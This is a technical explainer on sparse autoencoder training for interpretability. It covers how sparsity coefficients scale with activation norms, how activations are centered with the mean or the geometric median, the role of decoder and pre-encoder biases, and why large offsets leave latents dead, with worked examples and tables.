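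For the tanh penalty to level off at the same point relative to the data, c must change as 1/s, while λ_S changes as s² because the penalty is flat over most of the range. Suppose rescaling to unit mean square divides every length by 50, but c stays at 4. A contribution that had length 4.5 now has length 0.09, and tanh(0.36) is only 0.35. The latent receives about a third of its previous penalty, and that penalty keeps rising with its activation. The penalty is now close to L1 and causes the shrinkage that the tanh was meant to avoid.

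Anthropic also adds a small penalty on latents that don't fire, proportional to the gap between the threshold and the latent's activation. This penalty grows in proportion to s, so its coefficient λ_P scales like an L1 coefficient. The table converts all these settings for the same layer at n = 2,304. The L1 value is Anthropic's 2024 default, and the others are from its 2025 recipe.

| Setting | Multiply by | Average norm √n | Mean squared norm 1 |
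|---|---|---|---|
| λ for an L1 penalty | s | 5 | 0.1 |
| λ_S for the tanh penalty | s² | 20 | 0.008 |
| Constant c inside the tanh | 1/s | 4 | 200 |
| Bandwidth ε | s | 2 | 0.04 |
| Starting threshold | s | 1.1 | 0.022 |
| λ_P for latents that don't fire | s | 0.000003 | 0.00000006 |

Converting published values to a common scale makes them easier to compare. Anthropic's λ_S of 20 is about 33,000 times the 0.0006 that Lieberum and colleagues used in one of their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. At that model's width of 3,584, however, a λ_S of 20 amounts to a penalty per latent of roughly 0.56% of the average energy, about nine times the 0.06% that corresponds to 0.0006. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which also replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function, avoids ambiguity about units by stating that its smoothing constant of 0.001 is in normalized activation units.

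### One λ at three sites

If rescaling made sparsity settings fully transferable, the same λ would give the same L0 in every layer and model. Anthropic checked this directly in its April 2024 notes by training SAEs on three sites in small transformers, all with the √n convention, 131,072 latents and 200,000 training steps. The table gives the L0 for each λ.

| Site | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
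| MLP in a one-layer model | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| MLP in a four-layer model | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Residual stream in a four-layer model | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

At λ = 5, the highest L0 is 2.1 times the lowest. At the other two settings, the ratio is about 3. Reconstruction error also varies at λ = 5, from a normalized error of 0.066 in the one-layer model's MLP to 0.163 in the residual stream.

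These gaps look smaller when expressed in terms of λ. Interpolating between each row's entries gives a λ of about 7.6 for an L0 of 38.7 in the four-layer model's MLP, and about 4.3 in its residual stream. λ = 5 is therefore a good starting point for a search, since it is within a factor of two of the right value at all three sites. However, the table has no runs on raw activations, so it can't show how much of this agreement is due to rescaling.

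L0 can also change a lot when the squared error and the L1 norm barely do. Anthropic describes cases in which doubling the training time and halving the number of latents cut L0 by 30% but changed the other two by less than 1%. That could explain the gap between 38.7 and 33.2, but hardly the one between 33.2 and 69.9.

Layers rescaled to the same average norm can still have different L0s under the same sparsity penalty, because the norm doesn't determine how many features make up each activation. Suppose two layers both have a mean squared norm of 1. In the first, each token's activation is a sum of 4 orthogonal features that each contribute 0.25 to the squared norm. In the second, it is a sum of 100 orthogonal features that each contribute 0.01. Under an L0 penalty with λ = 0.005, the best SAE has an L0 of 4 on the first layer and 100 on the second. If λ is raised to 0.02, the L0 stays at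 4 on the first layer but falls to 0 on the second.

The mean's share of the norm has a similar effect. The decoder bias can supply the mean without any sparsity penalty, so in a layer with a large mean, the latents have less energy left to reconstruct, and the same λ penalizes them more heavily.

### One λ through the depth of a model

The tables in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provide a more extensive test. In a gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another determines how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. The paper's baseline is an ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty.

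For the baseline SAEs on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the researchers divided the squared error by the average activation norm, hoping that their settings would transfer better. This has the same effect on the best solution as rescaling the data. If the average norm is m, rescaling it to 1 gives a loss of E/m² + λA/m, which is just 1/m times E/m + λA. The gated SAEs didn't have this correction, so the tables allow a rough comparison. These are the L0 values for the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B:

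| Layer | Baseline, corrected for norm, λ = 0.00002 | Gated, uncorrected, λ = 0.002 | Gated, uncorrected, λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1 | 16.2 | – |
| 12 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 42.7 | 71.5 | – |
| 20 | 33.4 | – | 38.7 |
| 28 | 21.0 | – | 61.2 |

Without the correction, L0 increases steadily with depth, by a factor of 4.4 from layer 4 to layer 16 at one setting and 3.8 from layer 12 to layer 28 at the other. The algebra predicts this increase if the norms grow with depth and λ stays fixed. With the correction, L0 rises and then falls with depth, and its largest value is 2.5 times its smallest.

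The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the two columns of gated SAEs also differ from the baseline in architecture and dictionary size. In addition, the share of baseline latents still alive fell from 97% at layer 4 to 20% at layer 28, and having few working latents may by itself give an SAE a low L0. In Gemma-7B, two baseline SAEs on the layer 6 residual stream had the same λ but learning rates of 0.001 and 0.00075, and their L0 values were 10.5 and 29.8, respectively. A twofold or threefold difference between layers is therefore no larger than what a change in another setting can produce.

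At other sites in the same tables, L0 ranges from very consistent across layers to very inconsistent. For attention outputs in Pythia-2.8B, λ = 0.00006 gave L0 values between 18.3 and 24.2 at all five layers. For MLP outputs in Gemma-7B, λ = 0.00001 gave L0 values of 610 at layer 13, 321 at layer 20 and 20.5 at layer 27, where fewer than 2% of the latents were alive. Correcting for the average norm is therefore not enough to keep sparsity consistent at every site.

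There is less evidence that the other JumpReLU settings carry over. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that, with rescaled data, their starting threshold and bandwidth "transfer quite reliably to other models, sites and layers". They had used both on models ranging from one-layer models to Gemma 2 9B. They don't report a comparison with raw activations, although the algebra shows that a fixed bandwidth of 0.001 would very likely fail on some raw activations.

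### A normalized SAE for GPT-2

Another proposal addresses uneven sparsity by changing the SAE and its loss instead of the data. Its developer had trained ReLU SAEs on several layers at once with one L1 coefficient and found L0 values on the order of 100 in some layers and 10 in others. The proposed explanation is the one derived above. When a sparse reconstruction is close to its target, the L1 term grows roughly in proportion to the activation norm, while the squared error grows roughly with the square of the norm. The error therefore dominates the loss in layers with large norms, and the SAE becomes denser there.

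The proposed "normalized" SAE passes each latent's activation through a tanh function, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and lets the decoder columns have any length. During training, the encoder adds random noise to the pre-activations, which prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by using tiny latent activations and very long decoder columns. The useful activations are then either zero or close to 1, so their sum behaves much like a count of active latents. The loss multiplies the sparsity coefficient by the square of the layer's average norm, which applies the s² rule for an L0 penalty to the coefficient instead of the data.

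The developer compared two normalized and two ordinary training runs across the layers of GPT-2. In the ordinary runs, L0 tended to rise with the layer's average norm, though a straight line fitted the points poorly. In the normalized runs, L0 did not increase significantly with the norm, but it still varied with depth, rising through the earlier layers and falling toward the end, much like the corrected baseline in Pythia-2.8B. The normalized SAEs' reconstructions also shrank less, but these SAEs took longer to converge and had slightly higher reconstruction losses.

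The runs changed both the architecture and the weighting of the penalty, so they don't show which change removed the dependence on norm. The algebra suggests that the weighting alone would be enough. An ordinary ReLU SAE needs only an L1 coefficient proportional to the layer's average norm, or rescaled data with a fixed coefficient. The new architecture may still be useful for its effect on shrinkage.

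### Choosing L0 instead of λ

Researchers who rescale their data generally still tune λ. Lieberum and colleagues swept it for a given dictionary size to produce SAEs with different levels of sparsity. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sweeps both λ and the learning rate for each setting, over ranges where the largest value is hundreds of times the smallest.

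Another approach is to choose a target L0 and adjust λ during training to reach it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on synthetic data, calls the relationship between λ and L0 "nonlinear and model-dependent". Its training code includes a controller that tracks a running average of L0 and raises or lowers λ until L0 reaches the target. This works for both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, and it allows fairer comparisons between architectures at the same L0.

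Rajamanoharan and colleagues build the target into the loss, with the penalty

λ(‖f‖₀/target − 1)²

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained with a penalty that pulls L0 toward a target ended close to their targets with λ = 1, and their reconstructions were about as good as those from the usual L0 penalty. The target has no units, so it stays the same when activations are rescaled. Multiplying the activations by s still requires multiplying λ by s², because the squared error grows by that factor, but an imprecise λ matters less when the penalty pulls L0 toward a fixed number.

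Giving every layer the same L0 may not be desirable. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's 2025 method on synthetic data in which 11 features were active on average. L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of the sparsity coefficient λ_S instead of changing steadily with it. If that also happens on language models, the same λ_S could give different L0 values on two layers because the layers use different numbers of features. Tuning λ_S to make the values equal would then make at least one of the SAEs worse.

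## Subtracting the mean and the role of the decoder bias

Rescaling multiplies the shared mean and the variation around it by the same factor, so it can't remove the mean. Centering subtracts the mean from the encoder's input. Some recipes do this before training, some do it at the first training step, and others let the decoder bias absorb the mean during training.

### Three ways to center

The most direct way to center activations is to average them over a large sample and subtract that average, m, from every vector before training. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* does this with the mean of its training images, so that the latents describe variation around the average instead of an offset that all the images share. Reconstructing the original activation then requires adding m back.

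The decoder bias b can also subtract the mean, without any change to the data. If b is also used as a pre-encoder bias, the encoder receives x − b, so setting b to the mean m before the first training step centers the encoder's input. Training can still change b afterward.

The last option is to initialize b to zero. An offset missing from the output causes the same error on every token, and minimizing the reconstruction loss moves b in the direction that removes this error.

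Subtracting m from the data and starting b at m give the same training run if the SAE has a pre-encoder bias. Suppose an SAE trains on x − m with a bias β that starts at zero:

f = σ(W(x − m − β) + c)

x̂ = Df + β + m

Here m and β appear only as a sum. Writing b = m + β gives an SAE on the raw data whose bias b starts at m. The loss has the same gradient with respect to β and b, so the optimizer takes the same steps. Simon and colleagues rely on this equivalence to avoid a separate subtraction when using the SAE. Weight decay would break the equivalence because it pulls parameters toward zero, and applying it to β keeps the center near m, while applying it to b moves the center back toward the origin. Anthropic's recipes and Stevens's guide use no weight decay.

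It is worth training the bias even on centered data, because the dataset mean usually isn't its best value. For given latent activations and a given decoder, the squared error is smallest at

b = x̄ − Df̄

where f̄ holds the average activation of each latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this step to eliminate the bias from a sparse coding problem. The remaining reconstruction error depends only on mean-subtracted activations and mean-subtracted latents. But latent activations can't be negative, so Df̄ is rarely zero.

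Suppose every activation equals a fixed vector o, except that a quarter of the tokens also contain a feature of length 4 in the direction of the unit vector d. The dataset mean is then o + d. If the decoder bias b equals o, one latent can reconstruct every activation perfectly while firing on only a quarter of the tokens. If b is fixed at the mean, the other three quarters of the tokens equal −d after centering, which that latent can't reconstruct, so 25% of the variance stays unexplained. A second latent pointing along −d would fix this, but it would have to fire on three quarters of the tokens. A trainable bias avoids the problem because it can move from the mean to o.

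### What a pre-encoder bias adds

If the encoder has its own bias c, subtracting b before encoding makes no difference to which functions the SAE can compute:

W(x − b) + c = Wx − Wb + c = Wx + (c − Wb)

Replacing the encoder bias c with c − Wb therefore allows the subtraction to be removed without changing any pre-activation. Adding Wb to the encoder bias reverses the change. The inputs to σ are the same in both versions, so the latent activations, reconstructions, L0 and loss are identical whether the SAE uses ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK. The lowest achievable loss is also the same.

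Readers therefore can't tell from a released encoder how its developers trained it. The Gemma Scope encoders, for example, subtract nothing from their input, although Lieberum and colleagues trained them with a pre-encoder bias.

The proof needs a free encoder bias, and not every SAE has one. The TopK encoder described by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, is

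f = TopK(W(x − b))

Expanding W(x − b) gives an encoder bias of −Wb, which is set by the n entries of b rather than by a separate parameter for each latent. Without the subtraction, the encoder would be TopK(Wx), and an offset m would add w·m to the pre-activation of each latent with encoder row w, which is zero only if w is orthogonal to m. In this design, the pre-encoder bias therefore makes the SAE more expressive.

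### How it changes training

Two SAEs that can compute the same functions may still learn differently. Let e = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error on one token, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activations. These are the gradients for the two parameters that the subtraction affects:

| Parameter | Without a pre-encoder bias | With a pre-encoder bias |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias b | 2e | 2e − Wᵀg |
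| Encoder weights W | gxᵀ | g(x − b)ᵀ |

The extra term in the first row appears because changing b now changes which latents fire and how strongly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives a similar term for a probabilistic model that computes its latents from x − b. The bias fits the average residual when the latents are held fixed, but differentiating through the step that computes the latents adds a response term.

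The second row matters more when the offset m is large. Without a pre-encoder bias, every input used to update W includes this offset. Changing an encoder row by Δw then shifts that latent's pre-activation by Δw·m on every token, and the encoder bias has to change to compensate. This constant shift disappears when the pre-encoder bias b equals m.

A pre-encoder bias b can also revive dead latents, whose own encoder weights and biases get no gradient under a plain ReLU loss. Without b, these latents cannot change. Gradients through the active latents and the reconstruction error can still update b, which changes the pre-activation of every latent, including the dead ones. Revival may take far too long, however, when the offset is large.

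### The mean of a dataset and the mean of a token

"Subtracting the mean" can also refer to subtracting the coordinate mean, which is a single number for each token, averaged over that token's n coordinates. The dataset mean is instead a vector of n numbers, one for each coordinate, averaged over tokens.

Gao and colleagues write that they subtract "the mean over the d_model dimension", where d_model is the width n. They then scale each input to length 1. This is the coordinate mean, and it does little about an offset that all tokens share. Take two tokens with n = 4:

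| Operation | First token | Second token | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (13, −1, 0, 0) | (11, 1, 0, 0) | (12, 0, 0, 0) |
| Subtract the dataset mean | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Subtract each coordinate mean | (10, −4, −3, −3) | (8, −2, −3, −3) | (9, −3, −3, −3) |

Both tokens have a coordinate mean of 3. Subtracting it reduces the length of the offset from 12 to about 10.4. The reduction is this large only because n is so small. At n = 768, an offset in a single coordinate would lose less than 0.1% of its length.

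LayerNorm, the normalization step in GPT-2, subtracts the coordinate mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the coordinates. By default, Gao and colleagues train on the output of a LayerNorm whose learned weights they have folded into the next layer. That output already has a coordinate mean of zero, so subtracting the mean again changes nothing. On the raw residual stream of GPT-2, the subtraction would be nearly harmless because every later LayerNorm removes the same component. Llama and Gemma models normalize by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so subtracting it from their activations would remove a direction that later layers can use.

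Subtracting a dataset mean changes only the biases, whereas subtracting the mean of x's own coordinates multiplies x by a fixed matrix, which can be folded into the encoder weights.

Simon and colleagues list Gao and colleagues among earlier users of mean-centering. That description fits another part of Gao and colleagues' recipe, which initializes the pre-encoder bias at the geometric median. Extreme tokens affect the geometric median less than the mean.

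### From toy problems to firing rates

Bricken and colleagues added the pre-encoder bias after their autoencoder failed on toy problems whose data included a bias. It did not produce the "bounce plots" they had described in earlier work until they added a learned bias to both the decoder's output and the encoder's input. They credit Hobbhahn's observations as the motivation and list this change first among modifications sorted roughly by importance.

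If the toy autoencoders already had an encoder bias, as the final design does, the subtraction can't have made them more expressive, so it must have helped training. Bricken and colleagues don't separate the effect of the input bias from that of the output bias, and they describe their support for the design changes as intuition and anecdotal evidence. They initialized the bias to the geometric median of the dataset. Simon and colleagues mistakenly say it was initialized to the mean, but the difference is small on most models.

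By April 2024, Anthropic had stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the autoencoder's input and was initializing both the encoder and decoder biases to zero. It didn't explain the change in its notes. The team's stated goal was a lower loss, but it also welcomed simpler setups with roughly the same loss, so the subtraction may no longer have helped enough to justify the extra step.

In January 2025, Anthropic still initialized the decoder bias to zero but changed how it initialized the encoder biases. It used a sample of the data to set each latent's bias so that the latent fired on 10,000/M of the tokens, where M is the number of latents. That rate is 7.6% with 131,072 latents and 1% with a million. In both cases, about 10,000 latents fire on each token at the start of training. A dictionary with fewer than 10,000 latents would need a smaller target.

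This rule cancels the offset in the encoder without anyone computing a mean. A latent's pre-activation before the bias is

w·x = w·m + w·(x − m)

The first term is the same on every token. The encoder bias has to cancel it to reach a fixed firing rate, and a pre-encoder bias equal to m would also cancel it.

In an invented example, two latents have w·m equal to −6 and 6, the varying term follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 1.1. With encoder biases of zero, the first latent fires on 0.02% of tokens and the second on 99.3%. For a target firing rate of 7.6%, the rule sets their biases to about 4.2 and −7.8, and whether each latent fires then depends on the token's content.

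The cancellation is exact only at the start of training. If training changes w·m for the first latent from −6 to −5, its firing rate rises from 7.6% to about 18%, even if its response to the varying part stays the same. With n = 2,304 and a mean of typical size for this example, rotating an encoder row of length 1 by only 0.2 degrees is enough to cause this increase. A pre-encoder bias set to m would prevent it. The rule also doesn't help the decoder bias, which still has to learn the offset from zero.

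Anthropic considers the rule for setting the starting biases important for avoiding dead latents, but the notes don't include a run without it. The same recipe also penalizes latents that don't fire, which the team calls extremely helpful for avoiding dead latents, so it is hard to say how much the starting biases contribute.

| Recipe | Encoder subtracts b during training | Decoder bias starts at | Encoder bias starts at |
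|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Yes | Geometric median | Random (PyTorch default) |
| Gao and colleagues, TopK | Yes | Geometric median | No encoder bias |
| Anthropic, 2024 | No | Zero | Zero |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Yes | Zero | Zero |
| Anthropic, 2025 | No | Zero | Value for the target firing rate |
| Stevens | Yes | Zero | Random (Kaiming) |

### The case for leaving the mean alone

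Most of the recipes in the table start the decoder bias at zero. Stevens advises against bothering with the mean because, he writes, subtracting the decoder bias lets the model learn it. His reasoning holds for the final solution, since a free bias can absorb any constant offset without reducing sparsity, and its best value differs from the dataset mean.

Some practical results also support skipping centering. Anthropic's 2024 recipe used no centering of any kind, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Simon and colleagues found that centering made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where the offset is small. But neither result shows that a bias will learn a large offset within a normal training run, and Simon and colleagues report models in which it falls far short. Since starting b at the center takes only one pass over a sample of activations, the argument for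 skipping that step is mostly convenience.

Stevens subtracts the mean only when initializing the encoder. He recommends building the initial rows from randomly chosen activations, centered and then blended with random vectors. Without centering, the rows would all point in nearly the same direction. If the mean is three times as long as the typical deviation from it, two activations with unrelated deviations have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 before centering and about 0 after.

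### Why the order of centering and rescaling matters

For a given s, centering and rescaling give the same result in either order, since s(x − m) = sx − sm. But the result does depend on whether s is estimated from raw or centered activations.

The mean squared norm splits into an offset and a variation:

mean of ‖x‖² = ‖m‖² + mean of ‖x − m‖²

Suppose ‖m‖ is three times the root-mean-square (RMS) length of x − m. In units where that RMS length is 1, the mean squared norm of the raw data is 9 + 1 = 10, and the mean contributes 90% of it. Rescaling the raw data to a mean squared norm of 1 divides every vector by √10, so centering afterward leaves vectors with an RMS length of about 0.32. Centering before rescaling leaves vectors with an RMS length of 1.

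The order of centering and rescaling therefore changes how strongly a given sparsity coefficient acts. An L1 coefficient has to grow in proportion to the data to have the same effect, so the same λ acts √10, or about 3.2, times as strongly when rescaling comes first. An L0 coefficient acts 10 times as strongly. For example, if a feature contributes a length of 0.3 when centering comes first, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 subtracts 0.05, or 17% of that length. When rescaling comes first, the feature's length is 0.095, so the same subtraction removes 53% of it and would switch off a feature half as long.

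In general the L1 factor is √(1 + γ²) and the L0 factor is 1 + γ², where γ is the offset ratio.

| Offset ratio γ | Offset's share of the mean squared norm | L1 coefficient acts stronger by | L0 coefficient acts stronger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 90% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 8.1 | 65 |
| 15 | 99.6% | 15 | 226 |

Simon and colleagues measured offset ratios of about 8 in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3 and about 15 in AlphaFold3. At those ratios, a λ tuned on centered data would be useless on data rescaled before centering.

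The same distortion affects SAEs that use the decoder bias for centering if s is computed from activations that still contain the offset, as in Anthropic's recipes and Gemma Scope. TopK SAEs avoid this distortion because they have no λ.

To fix this, it is enough to subtract the mean from the sample used to estimate s. The raw activations can then be multiplied by s without being centered. For b to start at the center of the data, it must be initialized to sm, because the SAE receives sx. If a layer's mean has length 90 and s = 0.01, b should start with length 0.9. Starting b at the raw mean would put it about 89 units from the center of the rescaled data, whereas starting it at zero would leave it only 0.9 units away.

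Explicit centering and rescaling can also both be folded into the trained weights. If the SAE was trained on s(x − m) with a pre-encoder bias β, the version for raw activations keeps the encoder and decoder matrices W and D, uses m + β/s as its pre-encoder and decoder bias, and divides the encoder bias and any thresholds by s.

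## Using the geometric median as the center

A few tokens with extreme norms can pull the mean far from the other activations. Subtracting the mean gives the ordinary tokens a shared offset they may not have had before. The geometric median is an alternative center that extreme tokens barely move.

### Summed distance and summed squared distance

For a set of points xᵢ, both centers are the point y that minimizes a sum over the data:

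mean: sum of ‖xᵢ − y‖²

geometric median: sum of ‖xᵢ − y‖

For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Nine values of 1 and one of 1,000 have a mean of 100.9 and a median of 1. The distances from these values to the median add up to 999, compared with about 1,798 for the mean. If the distances are squared before adding, the mean has the smaller total, about 898,000 compared with 998,000 for the median. If the largest value were a million, the mean would be about 100,000 and the median would still be 1.

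When the center y is the mean, the differences xᵢ − y add up to zero, so points farther from y have more influence on it. When y is the geometric median, the unit vectors from y to the data add up to zero instead, unless y is itself a data point. Every token therefore has equal influence, regardless of its norm.

The earlier dataset with one extreme token had activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −37), and a mean of (0, −9). The unit vectors from the origin toward these activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which sum to zero, so the geometric median is (0, 0). Subtracting it leaves the three ordinary activations unchanged.

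### Weiszfeld's algorithm

The geometric median has no general formula, so software approximates it in steps. The usual method is Weiszfeld's algorithm, published in 1937. *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem and Weiszfeld's Algorithm in the Light of Convex Analysis* (2013) derives it by setting the gradient of the summed distance to zero. Solving for y gives a weighted average of the data, but the weights depend on y, so the algorithm has to repeat the calculation:

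1. Choose a starting estimate y, such as the mean.
2. Compute the distance from y to every data point.
3. Give each point a weight of 1 divided by its distance.
4. Replace y with the weighted average of the points.
5. Return to step 2 until y hardly moves.

In the example, the mean is 28 units from the extreme token and about 9 or 10 from the others. The extreme token therefore gets about a third as much weight as each of the others, and the first step moves the estimate from (0, −9) to (0, −3.43). The next four steps move the second coordinate to −1.07, −0.29, −0.09 and −0.03.

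Step 3 of the algorithm divides by zero when an estimate lands exactly on a data point. *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* (Vardi and Zhang, 2000) describes a version in which the estimate then stays at that point, even if the point isn't the median. Vardi and Zhang add that it's hard to tell in advance which starting points lead to this.

*Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) gives two fixes for division by zero when the estimate coincides with a data point. One leaves that point out of the average, and the other adds a small constant to the denominator. Leaving points out can fail when the median is itself a data point. If nine values are 1 and one is 1,000, an estimate of 1 is at distance zero from nine points. Dropping them leaves only 1,000, so the estimate moves there, and the next step moves it back to 1. The small constant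 avoids this cycle and gives an answer very close to 1.

Vardi and Zhang solve the problem exactly. Suppose the estimate y coincides with η data points, and let r be the length of the sum of the unit vectors from y to all the other points. If r is no larger than η, the others can't pull y away, so y is the median. Otherwise, the next estimate is

(1 − η/r) × (Weiszfeld step without the points at y) + (η/r) × y

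This version provably converges from any starting point. In the four-token example, the original algorithm stays at (0, 1) if it starts there. The modified one computes r = 2.41 and η = 1, then moves to (0, 0.02) in one step. For real activations with thousands of coordinates, an estimate that starts at the mean is unlikely to land exactly on a data point, so the small constant is usually enough.

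### The 50% breakdown point

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that, if corrupted, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad point can move the mean arbitrarily far. The geometric median has a breakdown point of 50%.

Simon and colleagues describe this as meaning that up to half the activations can be corrupted without affecting the estimate, which is too strong. Corrupted points do move the median, but only by a limited amount. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proves a limit. If a fraction α of the points can be anywhere and the rest lie within a distance R of some center, the median is at most

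R(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

from that center. The limit grows without bound as α approaches one half.

This is a worst case, and the actual shift is often much smaller. Suppose the ordinary activations all lie at distance R from their center, in directions roughly perpendicular to a distant group of extreme tokens. Balancing the unit vectors then gives a shift of αR/√(1 − 2α). The table compares this shift with that of the mean, in units of R, when the extreme tokens are 100R away.

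| Share of extreme tokens | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median | Minsker's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 25 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| 49% | 49 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

### Starting the decoder bias at the median

Gao and colleagues followed Bricken and colleagues in initializing the decoder bias to the geometric median. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on MLP activations taken after a ReLU, so every coordinate was zero or positive and the center of the activations was almost certain to be offset from zero. They didn't report a comparison with the mean.

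In SAELens, the `apply_b_dec_to_input` setting controls whether the encoder subtracts the decoder bias from its input. The developers consider centering the input a good idea, but this setting doesn't determine the bias's initial value, and the example configurations in their training guide don't set one. A user who wants to start at the geometric median can compute it separately and copy it into the decoder bias before the first training step. This centers the encoder's input only if `apply_b_dec_to_input` is on.

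### Median and mean in 19 models

Simon and colleagues compared the geometric median and the mean across 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. In 15 of them, the two centers were so close that the choice made no practical difference. This may be because activations are often at similar distances from the mean in high-dimensional data without extreme tokens. If all the distances are equal, Weiszfeld's algorithm weights every activation equally and its first step returns the mean, so the two centers coincide.

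The exceptions were two DINOv3 vision models and two ModernBERT language models, in which a small fraction of tokens with extreme norms made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of these models, the mean also pointed in a very different direction from the median, with a cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.72.

The researchers then measured the share of dead latents in randomly initialized TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 64, using 100,000 held-out tokens:

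| Center subtracted | DINOv3-B, layer 3 | DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | ModernBERT, layer 16 | ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 87.6% | 55.1% | 34.5% |
| Mean | 91.7% | 59.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Geometric median | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than not centering at all. A shared offset can keep latents from ever activating, and some simple geometry shows how a bad center can make the offset larger. Take the length of the median as 1, and suppose the mean has length ρ and a cosine similarity of q with the median. After subtracting the mean, the ordinary tokens have an offset of length

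√(ρ² + 1 − 2ρq)

The new offset is longer than the original, which has length 1, whenever ρ is greater than 2q. If the reported ranges apply to the layers in the table, the new offset is 1.2 to 5.3 times as long as the original for the three models whose mean points in a different direction. That would fit with three models getting worse.

For each model, Simon and colleagues chose the layer where the two methods differed most, so the table shows how badly the mean can fail. The median's average benefit across a model's layers could be much smaller.

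### Sample size and other robust centers

Simon and colleagues compute the median from only 500 tokens. If the tokens are independent and none have extreme activations, the estimated center is off by about 1/√500, or 4.5%, of the typical distance between an activation and the center. Subtracting this estimate therefore leaves almost no shared offset.

Extreme tokens make a mean from such a small sample much less reliable. Suppose one token in every 1,024 has 310 times the norm of the rest, as in the earlier Llama-based example. A random sample of 500 tokens has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, that token shifts the mean by about 0.62 times the norm of an ordinary token, but shifts the geometric median by about 0.2% of the typical distance from the center.

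On these models, trimmed means, which discard a fixed share of the most extreme values, gave essentially the same results as the geometric median. So did the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately and needs no iteration. The evidence therefore supports limiting the influence of extreme tokens, but doesn't favor the geometric median over other robust centers.

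Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median partly because it doesn't require choosing how much to trim. They also call it affine-equivariant, but Vardi and Zhang point out that it isn't. Stretching the data along one direction doesn't always stretch the estimate in the same way. For example, the geometric median of an equilateral triangle's corners is the triangle's centroid. Flattening the triangle until one angle exceeds 120 degrees moves the median to that corner, while the mean remains at the centroid.

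If the activations are shifted, rotated or all multiplied by one constant, their geometric median changes in the same way. A median computed on raw activations can therefore be multiplied by the scaling factor s and used on the rescaled ones. If each coordinate has its own scaling factor, the median has to be computed again.

### Limits of the comparison

The two language models in the table are encoders, which read a whole passage in both directions and don't generate text. The text-generating models in the suite are GPT-2 and two sizes of Pythia, the largest with 410 million parameters. All three are among the 15 models where the choice didn't matter. The comparison doesn't include Llama, Gemma or Qwen. A start marker with a very large norm could shift the mean in those models too, but leaving such markers out of the sample may remove most of the difference.

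All the figures in the table also come from untrained SAEs. Simon and colleagues train SAEs with what they call mean-centering, but their default center is the geometric median. Those runs don't show how many latents that die because of a badly placed mean would recover, or whether starting from the median leads to better reconstructions than starting from the mean.

Training may also move the bias away from the median. The reconstruction loss uses squared error, so if the latents contribute nothing, the best bias is the mean. In the four-token example, training initially pulls a bias that starts at (0, 0) toward (0, −9). Once a latent reconstructs the extreme token, most of that pull disappears. If that latent is the only active one and always reconstructs the token exactly, the best bias is the mean of the other three activations, about (0, 0.33), which is close to the median. How far the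 bias moves before then depends on how quickly the latent learns the extreme token and how quickly the bias can change.

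## Why a large mean leaves latents dead at initialization

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same dictionary size and k on a range of models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. Within ESM3, the share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Most of the dead latents were already dead before the first training step, although the researchers had expected outliers to disrupt the gradients and kill latents gradually.

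### A constant part and a varying part

Before training, the biases are zero and each encoder row w is a random vector of length 1. A latent's pre-activation then splits into the same two parts as in the firing-rate example, with μ as the mean activation:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

A latent's pre-activation is the sum of a shift, which is the same on every token, and a signal, which varies between tokens. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate has a shift of 10, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10. The signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so the first latent is positive on every token and the second is never positive. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that coordinate respond to the content of the token.

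The offset ratio, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, measures the size of the mean relative to the variation around it. Here σ is the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations, and its norm equals the root-mean-square distance between the activations and their mean. When γ = 5, the mean is therefore five times as long as a typical deviation from it. The four-token dataset centered on (10, 0) has γ = 10.

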